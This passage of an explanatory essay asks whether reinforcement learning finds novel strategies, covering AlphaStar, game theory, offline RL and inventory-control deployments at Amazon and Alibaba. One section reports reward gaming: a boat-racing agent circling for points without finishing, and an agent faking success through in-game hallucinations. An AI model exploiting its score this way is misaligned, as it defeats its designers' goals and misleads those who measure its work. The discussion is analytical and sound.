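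AlphaStar therefore started by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Later training penalised it for departing from this imitation and sometimes rewarded it for following the build order of a human game. In a smaller experiment, the researchers measured how much each use of human data helped. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent scores 418.

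| Use of human data | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no RL | 936 |
| RL that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from imitation | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

As in Diplomacy, the program improved most when RL training continued to keep it close to human play. The experiment limited training to 10 billion steps, so it doesn't prove that an agent could never learn the game without human data.

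Plain self-play has a further problem in StarCraft, because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent may learn to beat its latest copy while forgetting how to beat an older one. DeepMind's answer was league training, in which 12 agents trained together for 44 days and regularly added frozen copies of themselves to a pool of opponents:

- **Main agents** trained to beat everyone, including themselves and all the frozen copies. They met an old opponent more often if they tended to lose to it. In the simplest version of the formula, an agent that beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would play 7%, 36% and 57% of these games against them.
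- **Main exploiters** trained only to beat the main agents, which then had to fix the weaknesses these exploiters found.
- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

This is similar to training attackers against KataGo, except that the attacks were part of AlphaStar's training from the start.

### Was AlphaStar clever or just fast?

In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. DeepMind's January 2019 post, *AlphaStar*, credits the wins to better strategic decisions rather than speed. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. But DeepMind later added that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. AlphaStar could also read the details of every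 visible unit without moving the camera. MaNa beat a prototype that had to use the camera, though it had trained for only seven days.

Critics argued that AlphaStar won through superhuman speed and accuracy. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, judged this mostly correct but found the comparison harder than it looked. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why AI's Video Game Supremacy Matters for Managers* (2019) adds that a business may find it much harder to get as complete a view of its surroundings as AlphaStar had.

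DeepMind then made AlphaStar use the camera, limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, and entered it anonymously in online games. It reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. TLO said the new version felt fair, though he had advised DeepMind on the limits and co-wrote the study. The limits may have encouraged better strategy. In a smaller experiment, agents that could act faster performed worse, possibly because they spent more of their training on fine control of units and less on exploring strategies.

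Some of AlphaStar's strategies looked new to professionals. It built more workers than a base seemed to need. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on a StarCraft community site, lists this among the choices that professionals would question. DeepMind reports that the league first favoured risky early attacks, then dropped them for strategies such as this one. That suggests the extra workers helped against other agents, but doesn't show how much they contributed to the wins against people. TLO said AlphaStar used strategies he hadn't thought of. In DeepMind's second post, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), the professional Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer wrote that AlphaStar's play made him question how much of the game professionals had explored.

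### What agents needed from people

Libratus and Pluribus found unusual strategies without training on human games, so hidden information alone can't explain why AlphaStar and Diplodocus relied on human games. Agents have since learned other hidden-information games through self-play, including Stratego, in which players hide the identities of their pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which reached human expert level without searching ahead. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash ranked third among expert players on the online platform Gravon.

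More recently, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game. It learned through plain self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, with no reward except for winning or losing, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These results measure strength rather than novelty, but they suggest that agents depend less on human examples when they can play many practice games quickly. The researchers' simulator runs at more than 40 million frames per second on one processor. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft, so it is unclear how much a fast simulator would reduce AlphaStar's need for human games.

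More practice would not have solved DORA's problem. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that even with unlimited computing, an agent can't work out which of many possible conventions its human partners use unless it has data about those people or experience with them. This matters for economic settings in which an agent has to work with suppliers and customers as well as outdo competitors.

The new strategies also differ in how much they depend on opponents' habits. A well-balanced overbet doesn't rely on the other player making a particular mistake, which is one reason professionals could adopt it. Diplodocus's German fleets worked because French players failed to attack, and would probably stop working if those players learned to recognize the opportunity. It is unclear how much AlphaStar's strategies depend on opponents' habits. Its online opponents didn't know who they were facing, and Vinyals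 and colleagues acknowledge that their test didn't directly measure how it would perform against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

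## What do games give a learning agent that markets do not?

Diplodocus, which plays Diplomacy, could test its unusual plans for German fleets against copies of itself, and a failed plan wasted only computing time. A supermarket has no practice customers to test an equally unusual pricing idea on. Games also have stable rules and a clear score, and in two-player contests the opponent gains exactly what the agent loses. Each of these features makes new strategies easier to find or trust, and most businesses have them only in part.

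### A simulator that is never wrong

RL researchers control the program that generates their data, so they can try any action and produce millions of runs at almost no cost. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls this "simulator omnipotence". Economists mostly have records of choices that people made for their own reasons. If a hotel raises its prices whenever it expects a busy weekend, its records will show high prices alongside full rooms, and a naive learner could conclude that high prices attract guests. In a simulator, the agent could test this by setting a high price on a quiet Tuesday.

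The statistician Leonard Savage drew a similar distinction. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) applied his theory of rational choice only to "small worlds", where a person can decide in advance what to do in every situation that could arise. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, contrasts these with large worlds, where people have to leave some decisions until the situation arises.

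Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, says that a game is a small world almost by definition. Savage seems to have disagreed. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by his son, quotes him as saying that we cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess by considering every possibility in advance. Both can be right, because the rules of chess determine every position that could arise, but no person could think through them all. AlphaZero can't either, but each extra simulation lets it examine a few more, so more computing power improves its play. Computing power helps less in large worlds. Binmore grants that experts might have done better before the credit crunch of 2007–2008 if they had tried harder, but he argues that no amount of computing would have removed the surprises.

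Savage could give no general rule for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might take judgment and experience. A firm that builds a simulator of its market faces the same choice. It might include prices, stock and the weather but leave out the possibility that a large customer starts making the product itself. An agent won't learn to prevent this, however long it practises in that simulator, because it never happens there.

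### Practising under one set of rules and working under another

A Go program trains and competes under the same rules. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, would call this a kind learning environment, where the setting in which people learn closely matches the setting in which they use what they learned. In a wicked environment the two settings differ systematically, so more experience may not help.

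Hogarth and Soyer (2016) warn in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management* that experience can give people false beliefs, which they can then reinforce by acting on them. One of their examples is a manager who hires people with high test scores. She never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed, so she can't learn whether the test works. Another is a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue before predicting the disease, and he was always right, because his hands were spreading it. A shopkeeper can be misled in the same way if he expects a product to sell badly, puts it on the bottom shelf and then sees it sell badly.

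Hogarth and colleagues wrote about human judgment, but their distinction also applies to programs. An environment can change without being wicked. A learner that has seen several winters can prepare for the next one because it has learned the pattern of change. It has more trouble when a competitor enters the market or a new law bans its best tactic. Games aren't perfectly kind either, since KataGo practised against copies of itself and then met opponents who built rings, which its practice hadn't prepared it for.

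### What it costs to check an idea

Suppose a Go program tries a new opening that raises its win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 55%. A common standard for such tests is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of trials needed is then approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread / effect)² ≈ 7.85 × (spread / effect)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The spread is the standard deviation of a single result, which is about 0.5 when a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The effect is 0.05, so the spread is 10 times the effect and the test takes 7.85 × 10² = 785 games, or about 800.

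Now suppose an online shop tries a new page design that raises average sales per customer by 1%. Most visitors buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation might be three times the mean. The spread is then 3 / 0.01 = 300 times the effect. The shop also doesn't know what these customers would have spent on the old page, so it has to compare two groups, which doubles the number needed in each:

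n per group ≈ 2 × 7.85 × 300² ≈ 1.4 million customers

The shop needs about 2.8 million customers across both groups, which is 3,600 times the number of games the Go program needs. It can reduce this number by adjusting for each customer's past spending, but it is unlikely to get close to 800.

The 30 million self-play games behind AlphaGo's value network would be enough for about 38,000 tests of the first kind. An agent adjusts many choices after every game instead of testing ideas one at a time, so this is only a rough guide to how much more a game can teach it. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver said that self-play builds "micro discoveries" on one another millions of times. If each small improvement took 2.8 million customers to confirm, even a large shop could accumulate very few.

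Large improvements take far fewer customers to confirm, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A 5% lift takes about 57,000 customers per group and a 10% lift about 14,000. Business experiments are therefore better suited to confirming a big surprise than to testing the long series of small steps by which self-play often reaches one.

The shop also loses money when its experiments fail. When an agent plays against a copy of itself, one side loses each game, but no one loses money. Rawat notes that a badly trained bidding agent can lose millions within hours. The law also prohibits some tests. When the Chinese shopping site Tmall used reinforcement learning to set prices, it could not legally charge customers different prices at the same time, so it compared similar products instead.

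### Learning from records alone

Companies often avoid these costs with offline RL, which learns a policy from recorded past decisions without trying new ones during training. An algorithm that estimates the value of every action from these records and picks the action with the highest estimate tends to fail, because its estimates for rarely taken actions can be very wrong and it favours the ones that are too high. Rawat cites experiments where standard algorithms trained this way did worse than the half-trained agent whose decisions they had learned from.

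The usual remedy is the pessimism principle, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate:

Q̃(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

Here Q̂ is the estimated total reward from taking action a in situation s, and Γ (gamma) is a penalty that grows as the amount of evidence shrinks. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q̃. In a common version, the penalty is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the records show that action in that situation.

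Suppose a shop has recorded its profit per visitor at three prices, and the penalty is $5/√N:

| Price | Times tried | Estimated profit | Penalty | Estimate minus penalty | Estimate plus the same amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 10,000 | $2.00 | $0.05 | $1.95 | $2.05 |
| $12 | 100 | $2.30 | $0.50 | $1.80 | $2.80 |
| $15 | 4 | $3.00 | $2.50 | $0.50 | $5.50 |

A pessimistic agent keeps the familiar $10 price, although both alternatives look more profitable. The last column shows what happens if the agent adds the same amount instead of subtracting it. It then tries $15, learns more about that price, and lowers the bonus accordingly. AlphaGo's selection rule also added a bonus for moves it had rarely tried, which let it explore a move with a low prior. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) obtains its pessimistic algorithm by flipping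 the sign of such a bonus.

Pessimism is sensible for an agent that can't check its guesses. Jin, Yang and Wang prove that how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one depends on how well the records cover what the best policy would do. If the best policy resembles past practice, the agent can get close to it. But *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the agent will avoid rarely recorded actions even when their true value is high. Some methods go further and exclude rare actions entirely. Rawat says that one such method, batch-constrained Q-learning, can't discover the best action in a situation if nobody ever took it there, however large the dataset.

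A pessimistic offline RL agent behaves much like people showing the "hot stove" effect, listed by Hogarth and colleagues, in which people avoid an option after one bad experience and so never learn that it was usually fine. The agent also avoids options that have gone well only a few times. It can still find new strategies by combining familiar actions in an unfamiliar order, but it is very unlikely to play a move like AlphaGo's fifth-line shoulder hit.

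Even records of every possible action may not be enough to rank policies. Rawat simulated a shop whose customers get used to discounts and buy less when the next one is smaller. Of six policies, the best was to avoid discounts almost entirely. He then tested how well a standard method could rank the six from records alone. When the shop had chosen its discounts at random, the average correlation between the estimated and true rankings was −0.04, which is no better than guessing. The records covered every discount but contained few customers used to paying full price, because the random discounts had raised everyone's expectations. When the records came from a mixture of past policies, the correlation rose to 0.70.

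Companies can escape some of these limits by letting the agent explore a little once it is running. Facebook did this with Horizon, a system that decides whether to send each user a notification. Its policy was first trained on the old system's records and performed about as well as that system. The policy improved as daily retraining added more data from its own decisions.

### Why a good poker strategy works against anyone

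A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each will break even on average against any opponent, including one who knows exactly what she is doing. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, extends this to every finite two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. If x and y are the two players' strategies, which may mix actions at random, and u is the first player's average winnings, then:

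max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)) = v

In a two-player zero-sum game, the first player has a strategy that wins at least some amount v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a strategy that keeps her from averaging more than v. In a balanced game v is 0, so a player with such a strategy never loses on average. Bakhtin and colleagues note that well-designed self-play converges to such a strategy. If a poker agent close to that strategy bets $10,000 into a $100 pot, the oddness of the bet is no reason to distrust it.

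But the guarantee applies to the exact strategy, which training only approximates. KataGo still loses to the ring attack, even though Go is a two-player zero-sum game.

In general-sum settings, even exact play doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose a shop and a supplier each choose Monday or Thursday for deliveries, and each earns $100 if they choose the same day and nothing otherwise. An agent that practises with a copy of itself might settle on Monday and earn $100 every time, but it will earn nothing if the real supplier always comes on Thursday. The most it can guarantee itself is an average of $50, by choosing at random, which is half what it would earn by coordinating with the supplier. DORA had the same problem when it played with humans after practising against itself.

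Adding a third player also breaks the guarantee, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. Suppose three firms each name a partner, and any two that name each other each take $1 from the third. If all three choose at random, each breaks even on average, and none can do better by changing only its own choice. But if two agree to name each other, the third loses $2 every round whatever it does.

Bakhtin and colleagues report that self-play without human data also produced poor partners for people in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. But it has worked in six-player poker, which they describe as highly adversarial, even though that game has no minimax guarantee either. The number of players may therefore matter less than how much the agent depends on others' cooperation. Auctions are closer to poker in this respect. Long-term supply contracts are closer to Diplomacy, so a strategy that does very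 well in simulation may work only with the simulated partners.

### When a higher score is not what anyone wanted

A win in Go is exactly what the designers want, but most business metrics are proxies that can rise without the company getting what it wants. Some game scores have the same problem.

In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Dharna and colleagues describe another exploit, in which an agent learned to seek out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success at its task.

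A score can also mislead if it covers too short a period. Rawat simulated a fishery and included a policy that maximised each period's profit without regard to the remaining stock. It took 1.5 units per period when the fishery could sustain about 1. It earned more than the optimal policy until the stock collapsed, within about 15 periods, and about a sixth as much afterwards. In a ten-period trial, it would have looked like a discovery. Rawat programmed this policy to be short-sighted, but an agent rewarded for short-term profit would have an incentive to learn it.

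Companies can try to build their other goals into the score. Horizon's reward is a weighted sum of business measures. For notifications, it counts users' activity on Facebook and can subtract a penalty for each message, since an agent rewarded only for activity might send far too many. The people who choose the weights have to guess what the agent might do, which is hardest for strategies nobody has thought of. A company that gets a surprising result therefore needs to check how the agent achieved it.

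### Narrow controls and small gains

A wide choice of actions gives an agent more strategies to discover but also makes them harder to find, which is why AlphaStar needed human games to get started. Companies tend to solve this by giving the agent little to control. Rawat finds that deployed RL systems usually handle one part of a larger system that the firm already runs. Horizon controls whether a notification is sent but doesn't write it. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, RL estimates how valuable it will be to have a driver in each place, and a conventional method uses the estimates to match drivers with passengers.

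YouTube's recommender has far more options, since it chooses from about a million videos, but it only nominates candidates, and a separate model decides what the viewer sees. It learns from the recorded choices of earlier recommenders. To correct for their differences from the new one, each choice is weighted by the new recommender's probability of making it divided by the old one's. One lucky success with a video that the old recommender almost never showed could get an enormous weight, so the developers capped the weights at about 20. When they loosened the cap, viewing time fell by 0.5%. The cap makes training more reliable, but it also limits what the recommender can learn from unusual choices.

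Rawat says measured gains over established methods are typically about 1% or 2%, whereas simulations and tests on historical data report gains from tens of percent to more than 100%. His survey also includes larger gains of 9% to 13% from live trials in two buildings and five hotels. Almost all the confirmed deployments come from a few very large companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba, which fits the sample-size calculation that only a firm with millions of customers can reliably detect a 1% gain. Rawat found no confirmed deployments in healthcare or economic policy, and only historical tests in finance.

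These numbers don't measure how new the strategies were, but an agent that can adjust only one setting has fewer ways to do something surprising. Libratus is a useful counterexample because it found its overbets by choosing from a fixed set of bet sizes, though it could use any of them with any hand.

### What to expect in business

If these differences matter, new strategies should be more common in some parts of business than in others. Each prediction in the table could turn out to be wrong.

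| Feature | Where new strategies should be most common | What would count against this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact simulator | Problems with well-understood mechanics, such as some inventory problems | Most new strategies come from live markets that nobody can simulate |
| Cheap mistakes | Simulators, and large platforms that can afford many trials | Small firms find and confirm many small improvements |
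| Freedom to explore | Systems that try unusual actions, rather than learn only from records | Offline RL often produces methods that specialists don't recognise |
| Stable rules | Physical processes that change slowly | New strategies keep working after rivals and customers adapt |
| Clear score | Tasks with a result that is hard to fake, such as energy use | Agents told simply to make money find many acceptable ideas and few exploits |
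| Wide action space | Systems that control a whole decision rather than one setting | Agents with a single setting to adjust often surprise specialists |
| Zero-sum payoffs | Direct contests between two sides | Agents trained without human data cooperate well with unfamiliar firms |

These predictions will be hard to test separately because the features tend to occur together. A physical process, for example, usually has better simulators, more stable rules and a clearer score than a market does.

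### Could better simulators and general models close the gap?

The strongest reply is that none of these obstacles is permanent. Companies can build better simulators, and Hogarth and colleagues already recommend simulation as a way to turn wicked environments into kind ones. In their earlier experiments, people who experienced simulated outcomes gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. An agent could also learn a simulator from its own experience. In Rawat's fishery, two learners estimated how the fish stock grows and used those estimates to plan. Over 500 periods, they earned about 14 and 15 units less than the optimal policy. A learner that used trial and error without such a model fell 275 units short.

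But Rawat gave the two successful learners the correct form of the growth equation, which left only its parameters to learn. Nobody has an equation like that for customers. Errors in a learned simulator can also build up. If an error grows by 10% at each step, it will be about 17 times as large after 30 steps. A simulator that makes better predictions doesn't always produce a better policy, either. Rawat cites tests with a simulated running robot in which the correlation between the model's predictive accuracy and the agent's reward was as low as 0.07. An agent that searches hard for high scores may also discover strategies that score well only because the simulator is wrong.

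Large language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with a lot of information about how people bargain, shop and complain. DORA lacked this kind of information about its partners. A language model can also propose a new product or contract, which an agent that only sets prices can't do. Dharna and colleagues argue that AI already makes discoveries outside games, in controlling fusion plasma and designing chips, and that well-defined goals and rigorous checks can make surprising discoveries useful. But they warn that powerful general models haven't stopped agents from exploiting their objectives and can make the problem worse.

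A language model could suggest a thousand strategies, a rough simulator could discard most of them, and the company could reserve expensive customer trials for the few with a large predicted gain. Confirming a 10% improvement takes about 28,000 customers in total, which a medium-sized online shop can manage. The simulator could be inexact, but it would have to identify good ideas unlike anything in the company's records, where it has the least data.

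## What has reinforcement learning found in supply chains?

A shop that sells kettles has to decide each week how many to order. It loses sales if it orders too few, and ties up money and shelf space if it orders too many. This problem is simple enough to simulate well, so if games are a good guide to business, stock control should be one of the first places where new strategies appear. But specialists are hard to surprise, because mathematicians have studied the problem since the 1950s.

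### The rule to beat

Many firms use a base-stock policy, which orders just enough to raise stock on hand and on order to a target level:

order = max(target − on hand − on order, 0)

If the target is 120 kettles and the shop has 40 on hand and 50 on order, it orders 30. If the total is already above 120, it orders nothing.

The best target depends on the costs of stocking too little and too much. If a missed sale costs the shop $4 and storing an unsold kettle for another week costs $1, the target should cover demand 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the time. If orders arrive immediately and demand follows a stable pattern, no other policy does better on average.

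That result fails when deliveries take time and customers won't wait. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which only 15% to 23% of customers were willing to delay buying an out-of-stock product. Suppose the shop could sell 20 kettles a week and has 90 on the shelf. In two weeks it will have about 50 left. If the shelf is empty instead and 90 kettles are due in two weeks, the shop will lose two weeks of sales and then have all 90. It needs fewer new kettles in the second case, but a base-stock policy with a target of 120 orders 30 either way.

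Researchers have known about this weakness since 1958. An agent that beats a base-stock policy has therefore not necessarily found anything new.

### Replaying last year's demand

In stock control, a researcher can take a shop's demand from last year, change the orders, and calculate what the shop would have sold. This works because the number of people who want a kettle in March doesn't depend on how many the shop ordered in February. A record of a past Go game is little help in working out what would have followed a different move, because the opponent would have replied differently.

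Madeka and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, turned the company's records into a simulator. Sales understate demand when a product sells out, so the researchers estimated the missing demand from the number of people who viewed the product's page. If 5% of viewers normally buy and 200 people viewed the page while the product was out of stock, they would add 10 units to that week's demand. They also treated prices as outside the agent's control, since a large retailer often has to match its competitors' prices.

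One set of records can test any number of policies because the demand is the same for all of them, whereas in a general RL problem each policy might need its own trials. Madeka and colleagues prove that the number of products needed for a reliable comparison grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. Under their formula, comparing a million policies instead of a thousand takes less than twice as many products.

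Their training method, Direct Backprop, also uses the simulator's structure as a chain of simple calculations. Suppose a kettle costs the shop $6 and sells for $10, orders arrive immediately, and any kettles left at the end are worthless. Recorded demand was 30 kettles in the first week and 50 in the second. The table shows what the shop would have earned with four targets.

| Target | Kettles bought | Kettles sold | Profit |
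| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 70 | 70 | $280 |
| 41 | 71 | 71 | $284 |
| 50 | 80 | 80 | $320 |
| 51 | 81 | 80 | $314 |

One more unit adds $4 to profit at a target of 40, but loses $6 at a target of 50. Direct Backprop computes slopes like these exactly by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the simulation, then adjusts the neural network's parameters to raise profit. Training averages the slopes over thousands of products, and the network receives only the information the firm had before each order, so it can't memorise that demand would be 50.

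Many other RL methods vary the orders at random and estimate from the results which variations helped. These estimates can be extremely noisy when each simulation covers many periods, as Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023) point out in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*, which studies the same method as Direct Backprop under another name.

Stock control is therefore more like a closed game than it appears. Stock levels follow fixed arithmetic, the score is fairly clear, and past demand can stand in for future demand. But it resembles solitaire more than Go, because no opponent is trying to win, and a replay of last year's demand doesn't get harder as the player improves.

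Following slopes also makes some strategies difficult to find. Suppose the supplier charges $100 per delivery. A shop that orders 10 kettles a week could save $300 in delivery fees every four weeks by ordering 40 at once. But cutting this week's order from 10 to 9 saves none of the fee, so the slope doesn't reflect what the shop would save by skipping the order. Alvo and colleagues leave such fees out of their model because large retailers receive many products on a fixed delivery schedule. Direct Backprop has no equivalent of AlphaGo's bonus for rarely tried moves, so it seems better suited to refining a policy than to finding a very different one.

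### Amazon's trials

Madeka and colleagues first tested Direct Backprop in simulation, using weekly records for 80,000 products. They trained it on 104 weeks of data and tested it on a later 19 weeks. On a scale where a policy that knows the future scores 100, a standard base-stock policy scored 65 and Direct Backprop scored 79. Adjusting the base-stock policy by hand to correct its tendency to order slightly too much raised its score to 74, so fixing a flaw people already understood achieved nearly two-thirds of the improvement.

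In the first real-world trial, researchers randomly assigned 10,000 products to Direct Backprop or Amazon's existing system for 26 weeks. Direct Backprop held about 12% less stock, with no significant change in revenue.

The simulator behind this policy assumed that suppliers deliver everything the retailer orders. In practice, an order for 100 units may bring only 75, spread over several weeks. In *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network to predict deliveries from past purchase orders for 250,000 products. They added it to the simulator, trained a new policy, and ran two more trials, each lasting several months and covering thousands of products. The table shows changes relative to the existing base-stock policy.

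| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator used in training | Full delivery | Predicted deliveries | Predicted deliveries |
| Reward | No significant change | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Sales | No significant change | +3.4% | +1.8% |
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Quantity ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | No significant change |

The first trial is the one Madeka and colleagues reported, although they gave a smaller reduction in stock. Oddly, stock and orders moved in opposite directions. Incomplete deliveries may partly explain this, as may the retailer's ordering system, which rounds orders to meet suppliers' minimums.

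The gains in the second and third trials are valuable for a retailer of this size, but the second trial's gain is hard to interpret. The learned policy held 11% more stock, and the reward, which is sales revenue minus the cost of buying stock, does not separately charge for storing it. The third trial is a fairer comparison because the researchers chose a policy they expected to hold about as much stock as the old one.

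Both gains are much smaller than in the simulation, where the new policy earned 17.8% more than a base-stock policy and the policy trained on full deliveries earned 9.6% more than base-stock. Adding the delivery model therefore raised simulated earnings almost as much as switching from base-stock to RL.

Andaz and colleagues also found that the new policy placed larger orders than its predecessor for products whose suppliers tended to under-deliver. This is sensible but hardly new, since they describe adjusting an order for the average shortfall as a common rule of thumb.

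### Rules the agents rediscovered

A policy is easier to examine when theory already gives the right answer. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) trained agents on five textbook problems using a version of Direct Backprop. Each agent learned from 40,000 simulated products. It received each product's costs and last 32 periods of demand, but no information about how demand was generated or what kind of rule to use.

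| Problem | What theory recommends | What the agent learned | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders arrive at once | Order up to one target | The same rule | Equal to the textbook rule with the same demand history |
| One fast supplier and one cheap, slower supplier | Use a low target for the fast supplier and a higher one for the cheap supplier | Very nearly the same rule | 0.36% below the best possible |
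| The shop can return stock | Buy up to a low target and return down to a high one | The same pattern | Not measured separately |
| Stock expires | No simple rule | Often close to a base-stock policy | 0.5% to 0.7% below the best base-stock policy |
| Deliveries take 2 to 7 periods and unmet demand is lost | No simple rule | Different responses to stock on hand and stock on the way | 0.8% to 5.7% above a base-stock policy |

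The first three rows describe clear rediscoveries. In the simplest problem, one extra unit in stock reduced the order by almost exactly one unit, and training on as few as three products was enough to produce this pattern. The researchers identified the patterns by plotting the orders for a few products, and these plots don't show how consistently the agent followed each rule.

The problem in the last row leaves more room for invention, because nobody has a simple formula for the best policy. The learned policy's advantage over the base-stock policy grew steadily as deliveries got slower, even though the base-stock policy used the true demand distribution and the agent had to infer it. But the learned policy had the general shape that theory predicts, and it improved on base-stock where researchers already knew base-stock was weak.

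The result was similar with two suppliers, one cheap and slow, the other fast. As the cheap supplier's delivery time grew, the agent's orders to it approached a constant amount, while its orders to the fast supplier still depended on the stock in hand. Theorists had already proved that this kind of policy becomes optimal as that delivery time grows.

In theory, the best order never gets larger when the shop has more stock, but the agent's order did in some situations it had rarely met in training. This proven rule shows that the agent's most unusual orders were mistakes, whereas in Go it took long study to decide whether an unfamiliar move was brilliant or bad.

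Other RL methods have had more trouble with such problems. Alvo and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by Gijsbrechts and colleagues, who used an algorithm that learns from random variation. On six small problems with delayed deliveries and lost sales, the algorithm's costs were 3.0% to 6.7% above the minimum, using the best of about 250 combinations of training settings for each problem. It never beat a capped base-stock policy, a human-designed rule that limits the size of each order. Rawat concludes that the study's agents could match strong rules only after extensive tuning.

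Alvo and colleagues' own method came within 0.25% of the minimum cost on all 16 versions of the problem, with every combination of settings they tried. This shows how much the choice of algorithm matters. But even a perfect new strategy could have saved almost nothing more, because the capped policy's costs were already within 0.7% of the minimum on average. Go professionals had no comparable proof of how close they were to perfect play.

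### DeepStock at Alibaba

The largest deployment uses the base-stock rule as a starting point. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an RL system that orders stock for Tmall, Alibaba's online shopping site. Alibaba manages more than 100,000 products there in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million product-warehouse combinations.

In a standard RL system, the neural network would output the order directly. In DeepStock it outputs a target, and a fixed formula turns the target into an order:

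order = max(network's target − total stock on hand and on order, 0)

If the network sets a target of 120 and the total is 90, the system orders 30. The network sets the target from 190 pieces of information, including upcoming promotions, the season and social media trends. In the deployed version, it calculates the target by weighting five numbers: recent demand, longer-run demand, a short-range forecast, a long-range forecast and a constant. This lets the same network handle both a product that sells 10 units a week and one that sells 10,000.

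The formula guides learning without limiting which policies the network can express, because the target can depend on the stock. Suppose the best policy were to order 50 units every time. The network could set a target of 140 when the total is 90 and 150 when the total is 100, but it would have to learn to cancel out the formula's subtraction. A base-stock policy is easier to learn because it needs only a target that ignores current stock. Unlike Diplodocus, DeepStock has no penalty for departing from familiar play, but its formula makes the familiar kind of policy much easier to learn.

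The formula saves a lot of tuning. RL algorithms have settings, such as how far to adjust the network at each step, and engineers have to find a combination that works. Xie and colleagues counted how many combinations they had to try before two common algorithms beat a method like Amazon's on simulated data. The formula cut that number from 17 to 11 for one algorithm and from 32 to 7 for the other. On Alibaba's real data, testing a single combination takes about 24 hours.

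That comparison used a simulated problem where the best policy is known to be a base-stock policy. It therefore shows that the formula helps when it is right, but it can't show whether the formula would slow the discovery of a better policy. Part of the speed-up came from keeping stock within a narrower range, so the agent met the same situations more often and got less practice with unusual ones.

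In a more realistic test on Alibaba's historical data, the algorithm that Alibaba later deployed left products out of stock on 10.1% more days and held stock 6.1 days longer when it lacked the formula and the five-number weighting. Without this help, the method like Amazon's did much better, which fits Maggiar and colleagues' finding that such a method can learn the base-stock pattern unaided.

Alibaba then tried DeepStock on real orders in a July 2024 pilot covering 10% of its imported products. Compared with the change in the other 90%, the stockout rate fell by 0.83% and the average holding time fell by 9.5 days. But Alibaba had picked these products because they were doing badly and had a lot of room to improve. Such products often recover somewhat anyway, so DeepStock's actual effect was probably smaller.

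The rollout in April 2025 covered all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. This left too few products for a comparison group, so Alibaba simulated what its previous policies would have done with the delivery times that actually occurred. Relative to that simulation, DeepStock held imported stock for one day less and domestic stock for two days less, with no detectable difference in stockouts. The improvement was about four days for the best-selling domestic products and less than one day for the slowest sellers.

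Alibaba estimates that this freed 350 million of the roughly 5 billion RMB tied up in stock, and saves about 13.3 million RMB (a little under $2 million) a year in capital costs. In July and August 2025, imported stock turned over 20% faster than a year earlier, though other things may have changed too. By October 2025, DeepStock controlled all the products that Alibaba manages on Tmall.

These gains are over Alibaba's earlier systems, some of which already used RL, so they don't show how RL compares with people or even with systems without RL. Alibaba had used RL for some products since 2020. Other policies that DeepStock replaced forecast demand and then calculated an order. The domestic versions of these policies used a cruder calculation because there were so many products, which partly explains why domestic products improved more. The older RL system needed a separate model for each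 group of similar products and a dedicated team of scientists. Replacing all of these with a single model was a large part of what Alibaba gained.

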